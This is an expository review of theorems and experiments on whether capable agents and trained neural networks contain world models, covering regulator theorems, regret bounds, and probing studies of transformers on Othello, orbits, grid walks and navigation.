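Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to linear controllers that must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the controlled system changes slightly. Such a controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, it needs a component that accumulates past errors to cancel a steady push, or one that can oscillate at the same frequency to cancel a regular oscillation. Few animals or neural networks are linear controllers that achieve perfect cancellation, so the principle doesn't directly apply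 to most of them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that attempts to extend Conant and Ashby's theorem often need strong assumptions. They avoid these assumptions by changing what counts as a model. Suppose an agent and its environment always stay within acceptable limits if they start in a suitable combination of states. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environmental states that may accompany it and treat that list as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

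A doorstop also qualifies as having a model, but it has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial in this way, and hold that a model depends on the observer's choices as well as on the system. Because their theorem covers agents like the one in which Beer found no representations, it can't help decide whether such an agent has any.

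### How choices reveal a world model

A regulator with one fixed aim may succeed by always responding the same way, but an agent with many conflicting goals usually can't. Richens and colleagues use this difference to prove that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain a world model, meaning enough information to predict the results of its actions.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing what happens next never change. The agent always sees which state it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from, and it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in sequence, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. For every goal with a depth of at most n, the agent must satisfy

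chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The number δ is the agent's maximum regret, expressed as a fraction of the best possible performance.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. To find out whether the robot's choices reflect this, Richens and colleagues would have it push the door ten times, returning to the same starting position after each attempt. The robot can aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals.

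The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than r" for every r up to six, and "at most r" for every r from seven up. Someone who sees only these choices can work out that the door opens about seven times in ten. A robot with a maximum regret of 10% has to make the same choices around this point, because choosing wrongly at r = 7 would lower its chance of success from 62% to 38%.

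Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, a maximum regret of 10% and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Reducing this to 0.007 takes a depth of about 10,000, because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the depth. The bound is also weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, even a perfect agent at a depth of 101 could have an error of up to about 0.0045, which is more than four times P.

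The theorem also requires that the agent can plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must reach on its next step, no transition probability can be bounded from its choices. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Brooks's position for tasks that require only immediate reactions.

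The variety of goals matters because the agent's behaviour on any one goal holds too little information to specify the whole model, though its choices across many goals can hold enough. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A memoryless policy for one goal assigns one of the five actions to each state, so it can hold at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits.

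Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment of this size. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent must have learned what causes what if it keeps control of what it cares about despite disturbances. This can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a barometer's reading and the weather always change together. In a stable environment, an agent can plan well from their joint probabilities without knowing whether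 one affects the other. If someone might tamper with the barometer, the agent also needs to know that the reading doesn't control the weather.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and fully observes its environment. Real agents rarely observe everything that matters, and many choose their actions partly at random.

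For agents that choose at random, the maximum regret now has to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most r" and "more than r" could succeed half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose a push opens the door 20% of the time. A perfect agent would choose to aim for seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) rather than one success. But it would choose one success over eight failures in a row (a 17% chance). These two choices alone place the probability between 0.188 and 0.203. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

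The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes defines goals by the environment's true states, even when the agent can't observe them, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, a perfect agent moves at random until it happens to have made the required attempts, which works because there is no time limit. Its only real decision is which of the two goals to commit to at the start. It has to know the transition probabilities but never has to keep track of where it is, so this world model requires none of the memory that Marstaller and colleagues measured with R.

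Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, its choices may no longer reveal the transition probabilities. For instance, in a world where every state looks the same, such an agent can perform perfectly without knowing anything about how the states change.

### Agents that know only parts of their world

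Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the requirement that an agent do well on every goal up to a given depth. They consider imperfect deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any limit on regret below 100%, such an agent will exceed that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can add up, since an agent that is 1% less reliable than the best possible agent at each of 100 independent steps has 37% of the best agent's chance of completing them all.

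This means that a realistic agent may fail to meet the theorem's conditions because of a few hard goals, even if it knows most of its environment very well. It doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance and use only a small subset of the goals in their proof.

Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. If an agent passes the goals that isolate a transition, they can guarantee that the estimate is accurate to within

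|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In one comparison at a depth of 100, this lowered the guaranteed maximum error from 5.31% to 0.67%. The first term shrinks quickly with depth, but the second doesn't shrink at all, so the improvement depends on a small δ. The check also requires a good estimate of the true probability beforehand, so it can confirm that an agent knows something about an environment researchers already understand, but it can't reveal an unknown one.

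They illustrated the idea in a maze with 625 states, where an agent planned its routes using an explicit model built from limited experience. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When the task depended on a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. The experiment shows that the check can find the accurate parts of a model, but it isn't evidence that models arise unaided, because the researchers built this one.

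Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, someone who turns left at every junction would navigate well in a town where every destination lay to the left. Observers who assume that an agent is competent may therefore attribute the wrong model to it.

### Prediction as betting

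*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses average regret, so a few complete failures don't make the guarantee empty. Its theorems also allow random choices and, unlike Cifuentes's, show when an agent with limited observations needs memory.

Nayebi's proofs treat prediction as betting. A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A test is a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them, such as seeing a wall after two steps forward. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, then carries out the actions whatever its bet. It succeeds if the bet was right.

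Let p be the probability of the event given the history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and one half. The best possible agent always bets on the likelier side, so it wins with probability ½ + m. An agent that bets on the wrong side with probability w wins with probability

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

Its regret is the shortfall, 2mw, divided by the best possible chance of winning:

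δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

The factor that multiplies w grows with the margin, so if every bet has a margin of at least γ, the average chance of a wrong bet is at most δ/c(γ). Here δ is now the average regret, and c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With a margin of 0.25, the event has a probability of 75% or 25%, and the constant c is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If the average regret on such bets is 0.05, the chance of a wrong bet is at most 0.05 ÷ (2/3), or 7.5%. As a check, an agent that bets wrongly 7.5% of the time wins 71.25% of its bets instead of 75%, which is 5% fewer.

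The cap is looser when many of the bets are close to coin tosses. If the average regret over all the bets is 0.05 but only half of them have a margin of 0.25 or more, the cap for that half rises to 15%. For bets with a margin of 0.01, the constant is about 0.04, and a regret of 0.05 places no limit on how the agent bets.

A policy that always gives the same answer could still perform well if the answer were nearly always yes. Nayebi excludes this by requiring that the tests include enough cases where yes is clearly the better bet and enough where no is. Restricting the tasks this way fixes the main fault of the good regulator theorem, but an agent that faces only one-sided bets still doesn't need to predict anything.

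Even perfect bets show only which side of 50% a probability lies on. An agent that expects heads 60% of the time bets the same way as one that expects heads 90% of the time. Nayebi proves that two environments can differ in their probabilities while calling for the same bet on every possible test. Recovering the probabilities requires a different kind of test, in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent has no regret on tests with ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05. The agent must therefore know a probability more precisely when the tests measure it more finely.

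### Histories that memory must keep apart

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns an agent whose bets depend on its history only through a summary M, its memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation and leave M in the same state, but a test separates them, so that the event has probability at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. The agent should bet yes after the first history and no after the second.

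Because M is the same, the agent bets yes with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. These average to exactly one half, whatever q is, so the agent's average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2. For an evaluation that draws pairs of histories and tests at random, this gives

average regret ≥ A × c(γ)/2

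where A is the chance of drawing a pair that the memory confuses together with a test that separates it.

With a margin of 0.25, if 30% of draws combine a confused pair with a test that separates it, the agent's average regret is at least 0.3 × (2/3) ÷ 2, or 10%. By the same formula, if its average regret is 5%, at most 15% of draws can be of this kind.

This quantifies what earlier experiments with simulated agents suggested. An agent with no memory cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same observation, so it must do badly if many such pairs require opposite bets. The example of the driver who changes lanes to record which road sign they saw is consistent with the theorem, because the two lanes look different at the junction and the two histories therefore no longer end in the same observation.

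The theorem also shows that the agent uses the information in its memory, M, whereas a probe may find information that the system never uses. The agent's bets must differ between the two histories, and only M can make them differ. M therefore carries information about the agent's situation and guides its behaviour, so it counts as a representation.

### Modularity and agreement between agents

Nayebi derives a form of modularity by assuming that the tests fall into separate blocks. One block might concern food and another predators. Each block must also contain tests that separate histories by a clear margin. If a block makes up a share s of all tests, then the chance that a random pair is confused and a random test from that block separates it is at most

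2δ / (s × c(γ))

where δ is the average regret over all blocks. With a regret of 5%, a margin of 0.25 and two equally common blocks, the limit is 30% for each. For a block that makes up only 10% of the tests, the formula gives 150%, which is no limit at all. An agent can afford to know nothing about matters that rarely come up.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It means that the memory must hold the information needed for every common block of tests, but the same units could store all of it, without separate groups like the modules Kashtan and Alon found in their evolved networks.

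A related result applies when the right bet on the same test depends on a hidden condition that persists over time. If two such conditions often require opposite, confident bets, the agent's memory must register which one holds. Nayebi compares this to the way emotions affect many kinds of behaviour at once, but does not claim that such agents feel anything.

Nayebi's agreement result applies to two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests. Their memory states can be translated one-to-one, at least for the histories in the evaluation, under two further assumptions. The first is that neither agent's memory makes distinctions beyond those that confident bets require. The second is that whenever two histories support different confident bets, some of the tests call for opposite confident bets.

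Low regret does not by itself satisfy the first assumption. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks that contained information about tense, which their task never required. Two agents with different surplus information would have no such one-to-one translation. The translation also needn't preserve similarity, since one agent may use almost identical internal states for two histories that the other represents very differently. Nayebi suggests that shared demands could explain why trained networks and brains often have similar representations, but the theorem gives no reason to expect their tables of similarities to match.

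### Required information and required format

All of these proofs apply only to distinctions that the tasks test. Nayebi gives a mathematical example that amounts to a machine with a button and a light. In one version, the light comes on at random half the time and the button does nothing. In the other, pressing the button reverses whatever the light would have done. In both versions, the light comes on half the time whether or not anyone presses the button. But if nobody pressed the button and the light came on, pressing it would have made no difference in the first version and would have kept the light off in the second. An agent can therefore predict the results of its actions perfectly without knowing which version it has.

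The theorems establish that if a system performs well on tasks that require certain information, it must have that information in some form. They don't establish that representations appear only when they are useful, because they don't rule out an agent that knows more than its tasks require.

That form can vary a great deal. Suppose an agent must remember two yes-or-no facts, such as whether food is on the left and whether a predator is nearby. The four states of a two-bit memory can represent the four possible situations in 24 ways. Each bit stands for one of the facts in only eight of these. In the other 16, one bit records whether the two facts have the same answer, so it stands for neither fact separately. All 24 allow perfect performance if the rest of the agent reads the memory correctly.

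Three yes-or-no facts can be stored in three bits in 40,320 different arrangements, only 48 of which give each fact its own bit. Arnold and colleagues' networks had to learn about a partner with a three-bit mental state, and those that evolved with changing partners stored the bits separately. A theorem about accurate prediction can't explain that, because it doesn't distinguish between the 40,320 arrangements. Arnold and colleagues' explanation is that separate storage makes learning easier, but these theorems don't take ease of learning into account. Evolution and training don't choose arrangements at random, so the count doesn't mean that arrangements that mix the facts are more likely in practice.

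A recoverable model also doesn't have to be a separate part of the agent. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten trials for each, the agent faces 20,000 choices between "at most r" and "more than r". It could store the answers one by one, along with a routine for moving between states. An observer could then calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even though the agent never calculates or uses them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

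A list of answers soon becomes impractical because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. An agent with limited storage would probably have to work out its answers from something more compact, such as a table of probabilities. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to have an internal model, but it depends on a storage limit that the theorems don't assume.

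An intervention could distinguish the two designs. Editing one entry in a list of answers would change one choice, whereas editing one probability in a shared table would change every choice that depended on it. Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions this way risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt consistently to an edited model comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. But an experimenter can make the edit without assuming that the agent will adapt. If the edit had no effect, or only a local one, that would count against a shared model.

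The theorems assume good performance and don't explain how a system achieves it. Richens and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their theorem could explain how abilities such as planning and social cognition arose in nature without special pressures such as a complex social life. An animal that had to succeed at varied goals on its first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need a world model that could support these abilities. The theorem can't show whether any animal's ancestors faced such tasks or how they came to succeed at them.

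## Networks trained to predict or to navigate

Arnold and colleagues complained in 2015 that neural networks rarely showed specific correspondence with the world. Since then, researchers have reported such correspondence in several kinds of network trained by gradient descent. Most of these networks learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. This seems unlikely to produce a representation of anything else, because the loss compares the network's output only with the item that came next, not with the process that generated the sequence.

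### Why prediction can reward tracking a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example of a process whose hidden state matters for prediction. The process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states: A (a 0 comes next), B (a 1 comes next) and C (a random bit comes next). A predictor receives the symbols but not the states, and may start reading at any point in the cycle.

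If the last three symbols were 010, they must be the cycle's 0, its 1 and a random bit, so the process is back in state A and the next symbol must be 0. If the last three were 110, they must be the cycle's 1, a random bit and the cycle's 0, so the process is in state B and the next symbol must be 1. Both contexts end in 10, and a predictor that used only the last two symbols would be right half the time.

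The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, though the term implies nothing about conscious belief. When a new symbol x arrives, the predictor updates the probabilities η with the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the chance of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. For example, a predictor that starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then receives a 1 can rule out A. State B would have produced the 1 for certain and moved to C, which contributes 1/3. State C would have produced it half the time and moved to A, which contributes 1/6. After rescaling, C has a probability of 2/3 and A has 1/3. The same rule gives these results:

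| Symbols so far | A | B | C | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The contexts 01 and 10 require the same prediction for the next symbol, but the symbol after that is always 0 following 01 and 0 only a quarter of the time following 10.

A recurrent network has to keep these two contexts apart, because its internal state is its only record of the past. A transformer can look back at the whole input for each prediction, so it could discard the difference and recompute it when needed.

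### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from known processes to test whether the networks represented such contexts differently. They calculated the ideal belief state for each context and fitted a linear probe to predict it from the network's activity. One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The probe found a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity that closely reproduced the fractal.

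The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which context, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, which shows that the probe had not simply imposed the fractal on the data.

In Mess3, contexts with similar belief states also have similar next-symbol predictions, so the researchers used a second process to tell the two apart. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which call for the same next prediction. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions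 that it didn't need for its next output. The researchers could recover them only by combining the activity of all the layers, which makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction.

The network may not use all of this information. But the extra distinctions help to predict later symbols, and a transformer's activity at one position feeds into its processing of later ones, so training may have indirectly rewarded the network for encoding these distinctions.

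### Grid walkers

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines which statistics of a prediction problem produce the arrangement of a network's internal representations. Transformers learned to predict a walker's next move from its opening moves. The walker starts at the centre of a grid and must reach a fixed square in exactly 20 steps, with every permitted route equally likely.

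When the walker has to return to its starting point and there are no obstacles, the probability of each move has an exact formula. Let the walker be at (x, y) with τ steps left, and let u = x + y and v = x − y. Each move changes both u and v by +1 or −1, and its probability is

¼ (1 − (u/τ) Δu) (1 − (v/τ) Δv)

where Δu and Δv are those changes. If the walker is two squares to the right of the start with 16 steps left, it moves left with a probability of 32%, right with 19%, and up or down with just under 25% each. The order of its earlier moves makes no difference. Position and time together are a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else about the past improves the prediction.

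The researchers trained separate transformers on this walk, on one with two possible endpoints and on one with obstacles. In all three, the first attention layer computed x/t, y/t and roughly log t, where t is the number of moves so far. It gave the four moves opposing codes and averaged them. For right, right, up, down, the average is half a square to the right per move, whatever the order. These three quantities accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the network's activity at that point.

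Activity at this stage was also nearly the same across the three kinds of walk. The well-trained networks scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity index where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity fell sharply in later layers, which converted this activity into the move probabilities for each walk. The geometry thus reflected what is needed to predict the whole future of the walk in the early layers, but only the next step in the later ones.

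In the walk with obstacles, three squares allow only moves up or down, with the same probabilities at each. The networks still represented these squares differently. The researchers propose that attention averages the moves because this takes little computation and provides information needed elsewhere on the grid, and that the average gives the full position whether or not every detail matters. If so, the networks distinguish the three squares as a by-product of a computation that is useful elsewhere.

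Sixty recurrent networks learned the same walks as well as the transformers did. A probe could also recover position and time from their activity, but the networks mixed this information with other variation and had no separate stage for it. Prediction therefore explains why both kinds of network track position, but not why only the transformers represented it so cleanly. The study's main limitation is its simplicity, since every move in its world fully determines the next position and the researchers did not test the networks on unfamiliar kinds of walk.

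### The Othello network

The experiment that started much of this work used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the current colour of each disc, which a list of the squares played does not directly record.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square, and no information about the board's shape or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers removed all games with one particular opening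 move, out of four possible, from the training data, the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never encountered.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but slightly more powerful ones were wrong on only 1.7%. The more powerful probes were wrong on about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so they weren't computing the board by themselves.

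To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activity until the probe decoded a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network's record of the board therefore meets the usual standard for a representation.

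The network's representation of the board at first seemed fuzzy because linear probes couldn't read it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the earlier probes had been trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits the task because the same rule then covers both players' turns. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single direction to the network's activity flipped a disc in its representation of the board. Specific directions therefore corresponded to specific squares, the kind of correspondence that Arnold and colleagues had found missing.

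Later work suggests that the result isn't specific to one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even in a transformer with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout. Accuracy reached up to 99% in a test that matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

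### A collection of local rules

A network can represent the board without containing anything like the rules of Othello as a person would state them. A person would state the trapping rule once for the whole board, but the network seems to have many narrow rules for particular squares, and researchers have found individual neurons that follow them. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite a neuron that responds when a disc has just been played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

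Singh and colleagues measured how common such neurons are. They described each neuron with a decision tree, a chain of at most four questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the eight layers, trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then disabled the neurons that detect one pattern making a given square legal. Outside the centre of the board, this reduced the network's probability for the square to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the square legal, but in only 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules are clearly involved, but in most cases the network still gave the move a fair probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also cite circuits that pass on changes of ownership from one move to the next but don't fit these rules.

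A transformer's design may encourage local rules. A program would normally update the board after each move, which takes one sequential step per move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to follow a full game this way, and this one has eight. They also found that in the second half of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simple cues are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it was still using the board.

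Many of the local rules produce a representation of the board or act on it, so they are not evidence against its existence. They do count against the stronger idea that the network discovered a compact version of the game. But not every game-playing network is limited to simple rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela internally represents the best future moves, and that its choices in some positions depend on those representations.

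### Maps in agents that cannot see

The networks described so far only predicted sequences. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and a running record of its position and heading, but no information about walls or furniture. It earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

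These agents reached the goal in 95% of trials in houses they had never entered. Agents without memory almost always failed. When the researchers limited the memory to recent steps, performance improved until the limit reached about 1,000 steps, over which an agent travels about 89 metres. The agents mostly followed walls, and their internal states recorded when they had bumped into something. Ten of the 3,072 neurons were enough to detect collisions with 96% accuracy.

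To see what else the memory held, Wijmans and colleagues copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent it along the same journey from the beginning. The second agent took shortcuts and skipped the first one's detours. It scored 85% for efficiency, compared with 63% for the first agent, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower than those with a copied memory, so other differences, such as the second agents' own training, probably account for the remaining 9 points of the gain.

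A separate network could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the predicted and true open space averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent led along the same path. Positions visited on a detour were harder to recover from the memory than others, which suggests the agents kept mainly what helped them reach the goal.

The transplant and the floor plan show what a second system can be trained to extract from the memory, but they don't show that the first agent used the whole map. The memory limits are better evidence of use because they changed the original agents' behaviour, though they don't show which remembered facts were responsible.

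Two comparisons help explain why the maps appeared. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. Agents with a depth camera navigated well, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be recovered from their memories. They suspect that vision allows simpler solutions. Mirolli found the same pattern in simulated agents.

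### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests make networks look better than they are. In one version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A predictor that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Legal predictions are therefore weak evidence of a world model when most moves are legal.

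Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests, both of which use continuations several steps long. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether, given two sequences that lead to different situations, the network identifies the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

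They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence contained a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time.

| Training routes | Valid next turns | Location decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% random detours |
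|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |

In the detour test, the researchers occasionally replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The two networks trained on efficient routes often failed to recover, and when 10% of turns were detours they almost always failed. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each network's directions. Even the map from the random-route network contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to true directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the flaws in the network's map.

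The compression score exaggerates the problem somewhat because it counts any detected difference between two routes to the same place as a failure, however minor. The random-route network's map was flawed but good enough for most purposes. The network failed the compression test half the time but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of all turns were random detours.

A network trained only on the best routes gains little from representing side streets that those routes rarely use. Random routes make the whole map useful for prediction. The random-route network also had more data, but that alone is unlikely to explain the differences between the networks. The network trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many sequences as the one trained on shortest routes, and more parameters, but did no better overall.

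Othello fits the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when forced off its expected moves. Strong players use only a small part of what the rules allow. The amount of data could matter more here, though, since there were about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones.

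### Orbits and Newton's law

A network might represent what its task requires but be unable to use that representation for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by training networks further on small new datasets and observing how they generalized. If a network has learned that two sequences lead to the same state, it should treat them alike in a new task that depends only on that state.

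Their main example was a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted them with a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

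Networks trained on Othello also transferred badly. Vafa and colleagues gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks to predict the labels from a few examples. The trained transformer gave the same label to sequences leading to the same board 70% of the time, no better than a transformer without Othello training. It was worse than the untrained one at giving different labels to different boards. The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one type of network to output the full board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but the correct legal moves.

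This is compatible with probes reading the board almost perfectly, because a probe can find information that is largely unused in the network's further training. Editing the Othello network's internal board changed its behaviour, but the experimenters judged that behaviour only by which moves were legal. The original loss rewarded correct legal moves but not making the board easy to use in other tasks, so Arnold and colleagues would expect such a network to lack whatever organisation helps with later learning.

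*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for the orbit network. The network's designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code. The codes for neighbouring positions were therefore initially no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together. It never fully learned this, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its codes with an R² of only 0.86. The network therefore lacked an accurate basis for calculating distance, let alone force.

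Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numerical coordinates. Small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off, but adding noise to the training inputs fixed this. The networks then predicted well, but they still represented orbits as ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did, rather than in terms of force, as Newton did. Probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

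The result reversed when the networks received only the two latest positions instead of up to 100. Force rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is easiest to see from the standard approximation for a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

A network given two positions is missing only the acceleration, which gravity determines. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, a method that is less sensitive to errors in any one position.

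The networks with the longer context predicted more accurately, so representing orbits as ellipses gave a lower loss. Force became the main internal variable only when the researchers withheld the information needed for this better solution. It is therefore hard to call the Keplerian networks failures, since they used the representation that best suited their task. The experiment doesn't settle whether the short-context networks would apply Newton's law to new problems. The evidence for force comes from probes, and the strength of the sun's pull was the same in every orbit, so these networks had no chance to learn how force depends on mass.

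### Training on more tasks

If networks represent only what their training makes useful, training on several tasks should make more information useful, and information useful to many tasks should be worth storing in a form those tasks can share. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested whether two tasks share a representation by training single transformers on games from two versions of Othello. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear from the board.

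The networks represented the board in much the same way across games. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in a variant almost as effectively as a probe trained on that variant. Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy that had the symbols for the squares scrambled. The directions that stood for squares in the two games looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly matched directions. The network had learned the same arrangement twice, in different orientations, even though no symbol meant the same thing in both games.

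*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) compares networks trained on one task with networks trained on several. It reports that separate internal variables for separate features of the data appeared naturally during training on several tasks. A network trained on one task doesn't need to represent features that don't affect its answer.

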